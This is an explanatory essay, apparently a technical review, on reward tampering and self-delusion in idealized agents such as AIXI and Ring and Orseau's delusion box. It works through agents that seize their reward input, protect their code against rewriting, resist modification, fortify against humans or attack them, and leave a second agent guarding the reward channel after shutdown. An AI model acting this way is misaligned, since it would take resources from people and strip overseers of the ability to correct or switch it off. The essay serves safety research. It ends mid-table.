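This agent would choose the box over the honest plan even if it put the odds against the box's existence at more than 30,000 to 1. The main reason is that it is extremely impatient. If the weight fell by 1% per step instead of by half, the threshold would be 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or about 0.86. The box also has to be faster than the honest plan. If both took five steps, the threshold would be 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the box as long as the honest plan was sure to work.

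So an agent given a goal instead of a reward signal still has an incentive to control its inputs if it checks the goal against its observations. A robot whose goal is to see a clean kitchen can achieve it by looking at a picture of one. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world rather than its observations.

### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent aims only to predict its next input correctly, not to gain reward or bring about any state of affairs. According to Statement 3, it too will use the box.

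An agent makes an error when the observation it considered most probable does not occur. Ring and Orseau reason that each error eliminates at least half of the environments that were still possible, measured by weight, so the agent makes roughly −log<sub>2</sub> ρ(q) errors before it settles on the true environment q. If q has a prior weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, that is about 1,000 errors.

The agent needs to make fewer errors to believe that there is a box than to learn everything about the world that contains it, because the class of environments with a box has more prior weight than any one of its members. If the class has a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, about 20 errors could be enough. Once more than half of the remaining weight is on worlds with a box, the agent programs the box to output something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros. It then predicts zeros, is always right, and avoids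 the other 980 or so errors it would have made learning about the inner environment.

This argument is looser than the one for reward. It doesn't compare the expected scores from using the box and from waiting, so it doesn't show that a belief of just over one half is the right point to switch. The conclusion is still plausible for a complicated inner environment, where an agent that didn't use the box would keep making prediction errors for a long time.

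The prediction-seeking agent blinds itself by using the box, because the observations it replaces are its only source of information about the world. The goal-seeking agent generally has to blind itself too. The reward-maximizing agent doesn't have to, since it can overwrite the reward number and leave the camera picture unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and perceive the world. They find the two blinded agents more like human addicts.

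### The knowledge-seeking agent

Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. The agent seeks observations that rule out environments. If it writes the box's program, every environment that contains a box gives the same output, so the output cannot rule any of them out.

Suppose four environments remain, all with a box, and their weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the agent programs the box to output zeros, all four predict zeros, so the total weight stays at 1 and the score at −1. If the agent looks at the inner environment instead, it may see something that only the first and last environments predicted. The remaining weight is then 0.5 and the score rises to −0.5.

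In the general argument, no program for the box can reduce the remaining weight below the combined weight of all environments with a box, but observing the inner environment can reduce it further, toward the weight of the true environment alone. The word "consistently" in the statement allows occasional use of the box, since an agent that isn't yet sure whether there is a box can learn something by trying it.

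Orseau gave a more intuitive explanation in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said that an agent can fake a reward but can't fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows whatever it puts there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial objective with this property. He also distinguished it from wanting to predict well. An agent that wants perfect predictions might jump into a trap where every observation is the same, but a knowledge-seeking agent would see no value in that.

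Ring and Orseau ended by suggesting that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. In their view the other three agents have no inherent interest in their environment, only in some inner value.

### What the arguments assume

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for something more rigorous. Hibbard notes in his 2012 paper that the arguments for the first three statements are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally. The reward threshold is the most secure of these results because it follows from the setup by simple algebra, so most of the doubt about it concerns the setup.

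Ring and Orseau's largest assumption, made in a footnote, is that the agent has already explored its environment and believes in the box as strongly as the argument needs. Statement 1 therefore means that a reward-maximizing agent will use the box if it believes in it strongly enough. Hibbard restates this more strongly, writing that the agent can bring its belief arbitrarily close to certainty by exploring. Whether AIXI would explore enough to discover a box is a separate question.

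The agent also loses nothing by using the box. Programming it takes no time, because every action already includes a program for the box, and the program always works. The house robot, by contrast, needed 1,000 minutes to overwrite its register. If using the box reduced the reward by even 0.1 in every step, an agent that could get 0.9 without the box would gain nothing from it. In Everitt and Hutter's later model, the delusion function is part of the state of the world, so an agent has to act on the world to change it, and that action could be slow or fail.

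Finally, the inner environment can't read the program that the agent sends to the box. Ring and Orseau chose this for simplicity and to stress how much control an agent has over its near surroundings. People in the inner environment may notice that the kitchen is dirty, but they can't inspect the box's program, damage the agent or switch it off. They also can't punish the robot through its reward while the box reports 1. A reward-maximizing agent with a working box therefore has nothing to protect in the inner environment and no preference about what happens there. The second half of the paper changes this by letting the environment rewrite the agent's program.

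Statement 4 also has a gap. The first three statements concern agents that learn, but this one concerns an agent that already knows the true environment. Its score still depends on the prior weights, so it acts like a teacher who knows the answer and picks the demonstration that would rule out the most wrong answers. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, and they then treat it that way in their discussion. Orseau (2011) partly filled the gap in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* by proving that, for a class of horizon functions, a learning agent of this kind is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that the difference between its expected score and the best attainable score shrinks to zero. He later acknowledged that the agent works only in deterministic environments.

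### Noise that looks like knowledge

The restriction to deterministic environments matters because the knowledge-seeking agent can mistake noise for information. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this "self-delusion".

The mistake comes from the agent's score. When every hypothesis is a deterministic program, each program must fix in advance which random patterns the television will show. Each new pattern then eliminates nearly all of the remaining programs by weight, which raises the score. But the agent learns nothing that helps it predict the next pattern, so it can repeat the process indefinitely.

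In his 2015 book, Hibbard applies the same problem to the box. He writes that Ring and Orseau's argument works if the box's code cannot produce random observations and the agent cannot predict the inner environment. If the code could use a source of randomness, the agent could have the box produce improbable observations endlessly and ignore the world. The second condition fails once the agent has learned to predict the inner environment completely. The agent can then learn nothing more from the world and has no reason to prefer the world to the box.

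Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the definition. Their agent is called KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Its hypotheses can be stochastic, so "the television shows random patterns" can be a single hypothesis. It scores a percept e by how much the percept reduces its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

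$$u(e) = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w \mid e), \qquad \mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)$$

Here w(ν) is the current weight of hypothesis ν, and the entropy Ent(w) measures the agent's uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight.

For example, suppose that two hypotheses are equally likely. Both predict that a television will show one of 256 patterns at random, but a closed room is red under one hypothesis and blue under the other.

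| Action | Probability of what the agent sees | Surprise | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the television | 1/256 | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| Open the door | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An agent that seeks improbable observations watches the television and never opens the door, because it would find more surprise by watching than by spending any step on the door. KL-KSA opens the door. Once it knows how the television works, all its remaining hypotheses give the same probabilities to the random output, so it gains nothing by watching. The same reasoning answers Hibbard's objection about a random box.

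Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information and avoids traps it could not escape. They also show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI is not guaranteed to do.

*AIXIjs* compares three knowledge-seeking agents, Square-KSA, Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA, in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 tiles. The first two seek improbable percepts. When a tile that produces random percepts stood next to the starting point, they stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally. All three agents also ran in a maze whose only random element was a dispenser that gives a reward three times in four. Over 50 runs of 200 steps, they visited the following average shares of the maze.

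| Agent | Separate beliefs about every tile | Uncertain only about where the dispenser is |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Square-KSA | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Shannon-KSA | 72.7% | 65.9% |

KL-KSA did worse in the second column because its hypotheses differed only about the dispenser's location. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random. The other two agents stayed at the dispenser, whose irregular rewards were the only noise in the maze. What counts as knowledge therefore depends on the hypotheses an agent starts with, though an agent that considers every computable world would not run out of things to learn so quickly. The scores also partly reflect the planning software, which simulates only a few steps ahead and handles Shannon-KSA's unbounded scores badly.

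The Solomonoff prior creates a further problem because its probabilities can add up to less than one. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) both warn that an agent that seeks improbable observations may then fail to seek knowledge even without ordinary noise. Suppose that two worlds are equally likely and that one action produces the same observation in both, with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing. The entropy formula gives this action 0.5 bits, although the action can't distinguish the worlds. Another action produces a different observation in each world, but only with probability 0.1. This action can distinguish the worlds but gets only about 0.43 bits, so the agent prefers the useless one. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one corrects the ranking.

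Calculating information gain also takes a lot of computation, because the agent must track the probability of every hypothesis. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes such methods as theoretically appealing but hard to scale to tasks with visual input, such as Atari games or robotics.

Hibbard's remaining objections would apply even to a knowledge-seeking agent that worked perfectly. Its utility and horizon functions are very specialized, whereas designers want to prevent self-delusion in agents that do many different jobs. He also argues that it would be prone to harmful actions that serve its objective, and he expects advanced agents in general to seek information that others want to keep secret. A knowledge-seeking agent would have an especially direct reason to do so, because its objective is to learn what it does not yet know.

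## Why controlling the input leads to protecting it

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program, so an agent with a working delusion box could lose the reward it gets from the box. They argue that a reward-maximizing agent would then behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

### Code that the environment can rewrite

The agent's program is now a piece of text in the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever text is there. Each action has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action in the inner environment, and a proposed text for the agent's own next program. The environment returns an observation and the program that will run next, which may not be the one the agent proposed. When the agent compares plans, it takes into account which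 program will choose the later actions.

Ring and Orseau add a fifth agent, the survival agent. It scores 1 at each step when its program is identical to the original and 0 otherwise, and it looks as far ahead as the reward-maximizing agent. Knowledge of the environment helps it foresee danger, so it explores as long as exploring seems safe.

Ring and Orseau's Statement 5 is that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 is harmless, but action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. The lost step works as a punishment. Once the agent considers it probable enough that action 0 has this effect, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

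### When a reward maximizer becomes a survival agent

Statement 6 is that the optimal reward-maximizing agent is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. It holds under three conditions.

- Only two programs can ever run. One is the original agent and the other is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The box can change the reward number while passing on everything else, including information about the true reward.
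- The agent already knows its environment and has nothing to learn.

While the original program runs, it sets the box to report a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The agent therefore receives 1 in exactly those steps in which its original program is running. The survival agent is scored the same way, so if the two agents have the same horizon, they choose the same actions.

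This result depends largely on what the simpleton does after it replaces the agent. The agent counts the rewards that arrive after a rewrite, whichever program is then in charge. If the simpleton also set the box to 1, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced, and the equivalence would fail. The agent protects its own code only to protect its stream of reward, because in this setup no other program will keep the box at 1.

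Ring and Orseau think the result generalizes, and that real reward-maximizing agents with access to a delusion box could behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also expect an agent that has to learn its environment to end up behaving the same way. They prove neither claim, and Statement 5 is a reason to doubt the second, since a learning agent may stop exploring before it knows where the dangers are.

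### Which deluded agents can still see threats

The condition about the box's output matters for self-defense because the reward-maximizing agent overwrites only its reward and can still observe threats. A house robot whose register always reads 1 can see the evaluator coming toward it with a screwdriver. It can also keep track of the reward she meant to give and infer how dissatisfied she is and perhaps how soon she will come.

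The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an article about research by Michael Cohen and his colleagues, makes the same point with a different example. An agent receives reward when its camera detects a smiling person, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera. The agent can still plan how to keep the photograph in place, for instance by eliminating anyone who might remove it. The example works only if the agent has other sensors, because it could not see anyone approaching through the covered camera.

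The goal-seeking agent has this problem because it generally has to blind itself to use the box but may need real observations to stay alive. Ring and Orseau think it will likely either find a safe state and use the box there for as long as it needs, or pursue its goal honestly in the inner environment. They remark that it could reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment, but do not say which option it would choose. This is the closest their paper comes to describing a conflict with people.

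For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau imagine a simpleton that lets all observations through the box unchanged. If the simpleton replaced the agent, a complicated world would cause many prediction errors, so the agent has a reason to avoid being replaced. But this agent, too, has to blind itself to use the box. It needs information to survive longer, and gathering that information means making the prediction errors it wants to avoid.

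Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simpler related agent that scores 1 whenever its input differs from what it predicted. This agent has to keep its program, because a simpleton that receives predictable zeros is never surprised, but it must also seek out surprising input. So the knowledge-seeking agent, which Ring and Orseau recommend, continues to interact with the world, but it also tries to prevent modification and would therefore have a reason to resist people who wanted to change it.

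### Why more energy buys more security

Cohen's argument is meant to explain why a survival agent would take resources and not just hide. He says in the Oxford article that an agent that controls its own sensors can always use more energy to fortify them, and always will, because it maximizes expected future reward. It would use an extraordinary amount of energy to guard against the remote chance of a comet strike. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which the researchers wrote for a general audience, adds cosmic rays and meddling humans to the dangers. People would then have to compete with the agent for all usable energy, including what they need to grow food.

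The argument claims that extra energy can always lower the risk a little further, and that the agent will accept any improvement, however small. The second claim is true only if the agent gains more from the improvement than it loses by pursuing it, which we can test with a small calculation.

Suppose an agent has seized its reward and receives 1 in every step. It values each step γ times as much as the one before, and its chance of keeping its reward from one step to the next is s. If it loses the reward, it gets nothing more. The value of its position is

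$$V=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\gamma s)^k=\frac{1}{1-\gamma s}$$

With γ = 0.999 and s = 0.999, this is about 500. Suppose the agent could raise s to 0.9999 by spending 100 steps on fortifications, during which it receives no reward. The fortified position would be worth about 909. Multiplying by (0.999 × 0.999)<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.819, to account for the delay and the risk during those steps gives about 744. That is more than 500, so the agent fortifies.

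An agent with γ = 0.9 gives most weight to rewards in the next ten steps or so. Its current position is worth 9.91. Fortifying would reduce that to 8.98 even if it took only one unrewarded step, so the agent does not fortify.

The result changes if the reward keeps arriving while the agent works.

| Discount | Time needed to fortify | Do nothing | Fortify without reward | Fortify while reward continues |
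|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 100 steps | 500 | 744 | 835 |
| 0.9 | 1 step | 9.91 | 8.98 | 9.98 |

In the last column, even the impatient agent fortifies, because it loses no reward by doing so. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximizing agent is in this situation, since it can set the box to 1 with one part of its action and build walls with another. Before the seizure, a robot that spent the day building walls would have lost the reward for cleaning, but afterwards nothing else it could do with that time would earn it more.

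An agent that must give up reward to improve its security eventually stops improving it. With a discount of 0.999, it would give up as many as 298 steps of reward to cut its risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. It would give up 77 steps for the next tenfold cut, 8 for the one after that, and not even one for a fourth. Cohen's "always" applies to an agent whose reward continues while it improves its security.

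Such an agent may still endanger itself by taking resources from people, because this can provoke them. Suppose the patient agent could reach the fortified position immediately, but only through an attack that might fail and permanently end its rewards. At a starting risk of one in 1,000 per step, it would attack if the chance of failure were below about 45%. At a starting risk of one in 10,000, it would accept only about an 8% chance of failure for another tenfold cut. An agent that people are unlikely to disturb has much less to gain from attacking them.

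The Conversation article states two assumptions of this kind: that an agent could gain so much power, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in direct competition. Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends both but concedes that taking over the world appears to be hard, and he does not expect an AI of merely human ability to manage it. The agent would have to withstand every attempt to shut it off, including attacks with conventional weapons, and its plan would have to go undetected until people were powerless to stop it. Cohen's personal estimate, which he does not derive from a model, is a 5% chance that advanced agents would fail to win a winnable contest in at least one case in a hundred. He describes this figure as biased toward optimism.

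AIXI's unlimited computing power makes it easier to believe that AIXI would win if winning were possible, but whether winning is possible depends on what its actions can affect.

### The anvil problem

All of these calculations assume that the agent expects to lose its reward when its computer stops working. Ring and Orseau built this expectation into their agents, which consider what program will run next. AIXI's action rule has no such term. It selects the best action in every cycle up to the horizon, so it assumes that AIXI will still be there to take that action, whatever has happened to the machine. Wyeth and Hutter write that the original AIXI believes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

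Yudkowsky concluded from this, in a passage quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*, that AIXI and a computable version of it would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity, because they cannot conceive of an outside event that changes their own computation. If he is right, AIXI also has no reason to guard its computer and would not see a person reaching for the plug as a threat to its plans.

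The LessWrong post *The Problem with AIXI* examines several repairs. The most natural is to train AIXI to avoid danger by lowering its reward as it approaches, say, the edge of a cliff. AIXI generalizes extremely well, so it would soon recognize similar new dangers. But it would learn what its trainers punish, which is not always what would destroy it. Once they left, it could correctly infer that nobody would punish it for going near the edge. It might also suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom and jump to find out. To rule this out, the trainers would have to make it expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn.

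Another proposed fix gives the environment programs a special symbol for death, which they must repeat forever once they output it. The problem, according to the dialogue, is that AIXI has never seen this symbol. A program that reproduces the whole history and then switches to the death symbol is longer than some program that reproduces the same history and carries on as before, so the simplicity prior favors survival. Watching an identical agent die would not help either, as one reader points out, because AIXI would receive it as just another percept.

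Other commenters on *The Problem with AIXI* are less worried. One imagines an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places. Each time somebody destroys a machine, AIXI can no longer see or act there. It could learn that losing machines is harmful, and so protect the last one without a concept of death. Another commenter discussed the problem with Hutter and reports that he does not expect it to matter in practice. On this view, AIXI would watch its own body through its camera and model its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces its actions. Researchers have also proposed changes to AIXI's definition that might remove the problem.

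The same dialogue also claims that AIXI would seize its reward button and neutralize anyone who might interfere. This is consistent with the anvil problem, because AIXI can learn from losing its reward but not from losing its computer. If the evaluator takes back the key that controls the robot's reward, AIXI's history shows rewards of zero, and it can learn to prevent that. If she cuts the power to the computer, no percept arrives and AIXI learns nothing. Even if the shutdown were temporary, it would add no zeros to the history, and AIXI would only see that the kitchen clock had jumped to a later time.

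A Cartesian AIXI therefore has a clear reason to defend the register that holds its reward, and a much weaker reason to defend the processor next to it. In a real robot this difference may not help people much, since locking the door to the room would protect both. Cohen adds that a good plan would not depend on continued instructions from the original agent. It might set up a second agent that keeps guarding the reward channel after people have switched off the original computer. AIXI could see the advantage of this without foreseeing its own destruction, because broken communication links are ordinary events in its environment.

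### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AIXI can represent death after all. They interpret semimeasure loss, the amount by which a hypothesis's probabilities for the next percept fall short of one, as the probability that the agent dies:

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here ν(e | h, a) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to percept e after history h and action a. The interpretation is natural in one respect, because AIXI chooses each action in response to a percept and so never acts again if no percept arrives.

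An agent like AIXI provably values a future that breaks off exactly as it would value receiving a reward of 0 forever. Both add nothing more to the sum of rewards, so AIXI needs no symbol for death.

Whether the agent avoids or seeks death depends on the range of its rewards. Suppose staying away from a cliff brings a reward of 0.3 in each of the next ten steps, while jumping means certain death. Staying is worth 3 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays. Subtracting 1 from every reward usually doesn't change an agent's choice, because it lowers the value of all plans equally. Here, it lowers the value of staying to −7 but leaves jumping at 0, so the agent jumps. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than 0. They also prove that such an agent seeks death whenever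 it can if all rewards are negative.

They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself once it is able to and never becomes a threat. They admit that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. Negative rewards would also weaken the argument that an agent would seize control of its reward. If the highest possible reward is 0, permanent control of the reward channel is worth 0, the same as death, so the agent has no reason to defend it.

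AIXI does not know its environment, and what it learns about the risk of death is misleading. Suppose the true environment carries a 1% risk of death at every step. AIXI also considers a safe version, which gives percepts the same relative probabilities but carries no risk of death. Each step that AIXI survives slightly favors the safe version. After 1,000 steps, the weight of the true hypothesis relative to the safe one has fallen to 0.99<sup>1000</sup> (about 0.00004) times its starting value. Only death could count in favor of the true hypothesis, and AIXI cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it takes converges to zero, however dangerous that path is.

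The estimate can stay high for actions that AIXI never tries. If AIXI has always avoided the cliff, the safe and risky hypotheses have predicted the same percepts so far, so it may keep believing that a jump would kill it.

This weakens the argument for fortification when the threat is death. The patient agent in the example gave up 100 steps of reward because it believed it faced a one-in-1,000 risk at every step. If that risk is a risk of death, and AIXI has survived long enough to consider itself safe, it values its position at 1,000 and the fortification plan at only 905, so it does not build. But AIXI survives interference that only takes away its reward, so it remembers such events and can estimate correctly how often they occur. It therefore has better grounds for defending its reward channel against people than for defending itself against fatal events such as comet strikes.

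In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter question the link between missing probability and death. AIXI's mixture contains hypotheses with missing probability because no algorithm can filter them out. Such a hypothesis may just fail to make a prediction, and this defect need not correspond to a danger in the world. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. One way to decide under such ignorance is to assume the worst possible continuation.

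If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is an endless sequence of zeros, and the two interpretations give every plan the same value. In other cases they can lead to opposite choices. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has a weight of 1/2, and the weight halves with each later step.

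| Policy | Value if the missing probability is death | Value if it is ignorance and the lowest reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent avoids the risk if it interprets the gap as death, but takes it if it interprets the gap as ignorance, because the worst outcome it can then imagine is a reward of 1 in every later step. Negative rewards reverse this difference. Death would end the punishment, so an agent that interprets the gap as death becomes suicidal. Interpreting the gap as ignorance removes this behavior, because the worst continuation is then the harshest punishment forever.

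Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance justifies such pessimism. They mention that one could instead rescale the probabilities to always add up to one. AIXI would then assign zero probability to its percepts ending, and the anvil problem would return in full.

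## How a simplicity prior ranks explanations of where reward comes from

The house robot has a reason to overwrite its register only if it thinks the register determines its reward. AIXI must infer what determines its reward from its history, and many explanations fit that history. Michael Cohen sorts them into two kinds. Under a distal hypothesis, reward tracks the state of the world that the designers care about, such as whether the kitchen is clean. Under a proximal hypothesis, reward is whatever number physically reaches the agent's input. A robot certain of the distal hypothesis would clean the kitchen and ignore the register, while one certain of the proximal hypothesis would clean only as long as that was the best way to get a 1 into the register.

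The terms "proximal" and "distal" come from a philosophical puzzle called the problem of distal content, which asks why a thought is about a distant object, such as a tree, rather than a nearer cause of the thought, such as the image on the retina. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen writes that older arguments about AI risk assumed that a reward learner would consider only proximal explanations. He agrees with critics that this is unlikely, but thinks they make the opposite mistake when they conclude that the learner would consider only distal ones.

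### The magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne illustrate the two hypotheses with a magic box, which Cohen describes in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Nobody could build such a box, but imagining one removes the separate problem of measuring what people want. A camera points at the display, a program turns the picture into digits, and the computer passes the number to the agent as its reward.

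The designers can't avoid this arrangement by typing in "make the world better", because Cohen knows of no convincing way to turn such a sentence into a rule for choosing actions. Replacing the box with economic data wouldn't help either, because some physical system would still have to carry the number to the agent.

In this example, the distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. The two numbers are the same until something comes between the box and the camera, such as a slip of paper with a 1 on it that the agent holds up while the box shows 0.5.

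| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the box | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slip of paper in front of the camera | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The computer processes whatever the camera sees, so the agent receives a reward of 1, which rules out the distal hypothesis. The box was accurate throughout, so a better measure of human welfare would not have prevented this.

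The agent can't learn from the slip of paper exactly where its reward comes from. The number in the camera's view, the signal in the wire and the value in the computer's memory were all 1, so the agent can't rule out any of them as the source. It would need other experiments to find out which one it is, but it already knows enough to raise its reward with the slip.

### What data without tampering can settle

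Bayes' rule shows how the odds between the two hypotheses change. For a history h,

$$\frac{w(\text{proximal}\mid h)}{w(\text{distal}\mid h)}=\frac{w(\text{proximal})}{w(\text{distal})}\times\frac{P_{\text{proximal}}(h)}{P_{\text{distal}}(h)}$$

As long as the view of the box stays clear, both hypotheses give the same probability to every percept, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a million steps. The data can still rule out other hypotheses that fit neither pattern. Under the Solomonoff prior, if the proximal program is n bits longer than the distal one, its odds stay at 1 to 2<sup>n</sup>.

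This complicates the argument that AIXI would come to believe the truth about its reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that a probabilistic Turing machine can simulate the world, and they think AIXI's beliefs will probably be dominated by the true hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses.

For an agent of their own design, Cohen and colleagues prove that the weight on the true hypothesis almost surely does not approach zero. But a false hypothesis that makes the same predictions about everything the agent has tried also keeps its weight. They raise this problem later in the same paper, where they compare two models. In one, the world outputs the reward that the operator gives, and in the other, it outputs the reward that the computer has stored. If nobody has tampered with the computer's memory, both models can be accurate for the actions the agent takes.

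Ordinary mistakes can break the tie without any tampering. Suppose the house robot's evaluator has inspected the kitchen 100 times. Twice she pressed the key although there was grease behind the oven, which the robot could see but her camera could not. The hypothesis that reward depends on whether the kitchen is clean, with a 1% chance of error each time, gave each of those two rewards a probability of 0.01. A hypothesis about what the evaluator sees and which key she then presses might have predicted all 100 results with near certainty. The results would then be about 27,000 times more probable under the second hypothesis, which is enough to outweigh the penalty for being 14 bits longer.

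Such accidents are common when people give the rewards, so it is reasonable to claim that the key hypothesis will probably beat a hypothesis about clean kitchens. But the evaluator's mistakes don't help the robot distinguish the key from the wire or the register. It would need a hardware fault, such as a loose connection, to do that. The magic box never makes mistakes, but a fly on the camera lens could make a 3 look like an 8 and have the same effect as the slip of paper. In a clean, well-maintained system, such events might be so rare that the odds stay close to their starting point for a long time, in which case it matters which hypothesis is shorter.

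### Which explanation is shorter

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a way of splitting up the length of a program that predicts what someone in a physical universe observes. The formula comes from a comment by Wei Dai:

$$K(\text{physics}) + K(\text{starting conditions}\mid\text{physics}) + K(\text{pointer}\mid\ldots)$$

The bar means "given", so each part counts only the bits that the earlier parts don't already supply. The pointer is the set of instructions for finding the observer in the simulated universe. For the house robot, these instructions would have to locate the robot's inputs and translate their physical state into percepts.

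The description of the physics may be surprisingly short. In a discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagines a universe whose physics fits into a Turing machine with 22 states, though he presents this as a story, not an estimate. The pointer to the data may be longer, because the Solomonoff prior has no built-in preference for places where observers live. As Wyeth points out, the data might as well come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. Picking one place out of a trillion trillion equally simple ones takes about 80 bits, and the program must then extract data from it. In Christiano's example of a recording on a hard drive, the program has to read the magnetization of a small piece of metal that is moving through space.

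All hypotheses that include a physical world need these bits, so they cancel out when AIXI compares two such hypotheses. Any difference in length comes from what else each program must specify.

| Part of the program | Proximal hypothesis | Distal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | Needed | Needed, unless a simpler world also reproduces every percept |
| Location of the agent's camera input | Needed | Needed, with the same exception |
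| Source of the reward | The register next to the camera input | The location of the box and how to read it, or a definition of a clean kitchen |
| What to do if the source and the register differ | Nothing extra | Output the value from the source |

If the program simulates physics, the proximal hypothesis looks shorter. AIXI has to predict its observations as well as its rewards, so the program already contains a pointer to the robot's inputs, and the reward register is close by. The simulation also includes the evaluator, the key and the wire, so it computes the register's contents without a separate rule about kitchens. Instead of using that result, a distal program has to find the display and read the digits in the magic box example, or define "clean" in terms of particles or fields in the kitchen example. Specifying a human purpose this way could take many bits, and an AIXI that reasoned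 like this would favor the proximal hypothesis before running any tests.

The distal hypothesis is shorter when a program can leave out the physical world. Cohen's example is an agent that has only ever seen chessboards. One explanation of its rewards is that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward. The alternative has to describe the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. If the second program were 500 bits longer, its odds would be 1 to 2<sup>500</sup>, and playing more chess would not improve them. Cohen told Hear This Idea that such an agent would also have trouble testing the alternative, because it might have to use its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching.

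Most useful jobs fall between these cases. A model of a household might contain rooms, objects and people, together with a rule that a clean kitchen brings reward. The distal hypothesis is simpler here, because the proximal hypothesis has to add the key, the wire and the register. Cohen replies that an agent whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers already models these parts, so including them adds little complexity. He also predicts in his 2022 essay that many advanced agents will start from a pre-trained model of the world.

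Cohen accepts that some valuable work takes place in small artificial worlds, such as AlphaTensor's search for faster ways to multiply matrices. But such systems exist because a person noticed that a solution to the small problem would be useful in the real world. Cohen expects very advanced agents to be better than people at noticing this, which would leave their operators with little reason to confine them to a toy world.

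AIXI also differs from a practical learner in that its prior ignores running time, so a short program isn't penalized for simulating a whole universe. A household model runs much faster, but it needs a separate rule for everything that the physics would produce by itself. For an AIXI with a camera and a long, detailed history, this favors programs that simulate physics, and with them the proximal hypothesis. The argument concerns which program is shorter, not by how much. Nobody has measured these lengths, and no general method could, because K is uncomputable.

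### When an unlikely explanation is worth testing

AIXI can have a reason to tamper even if it considers the proximal hypothesis improbable. Suppose the proximal program is 10 bits longer than the distal one, so its odds are 1 to 1,024. The magic box shows 0.5 at every step, and the agent has 10,000 steps left. The agent would lose 0.5 of reward by making a slip of paper that reads 1 and holding it up.

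If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent learns that it can collect 1 instead of 0.5 in every later step, which is worth 5,000 in total. If the distal hypothesis is true, it learns that paper is useless and returns to its task. The expected gain from the test, before subtracting its cost, is

$$\frac{0.5\times 10{,}000}{1+2^{10}}\approx 4.9$$

This is almost ten times what the agent loses by running the test, so it runs the test even though it is 99.9% sure that its reward depends on the number on the box. Once the test succeeds, the agent has no more doubts and has a good reason to keep the paper in place.

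| Extra length of the proximal program | Odds of proximal to distal | Expected gain from the test | Worth a cost of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
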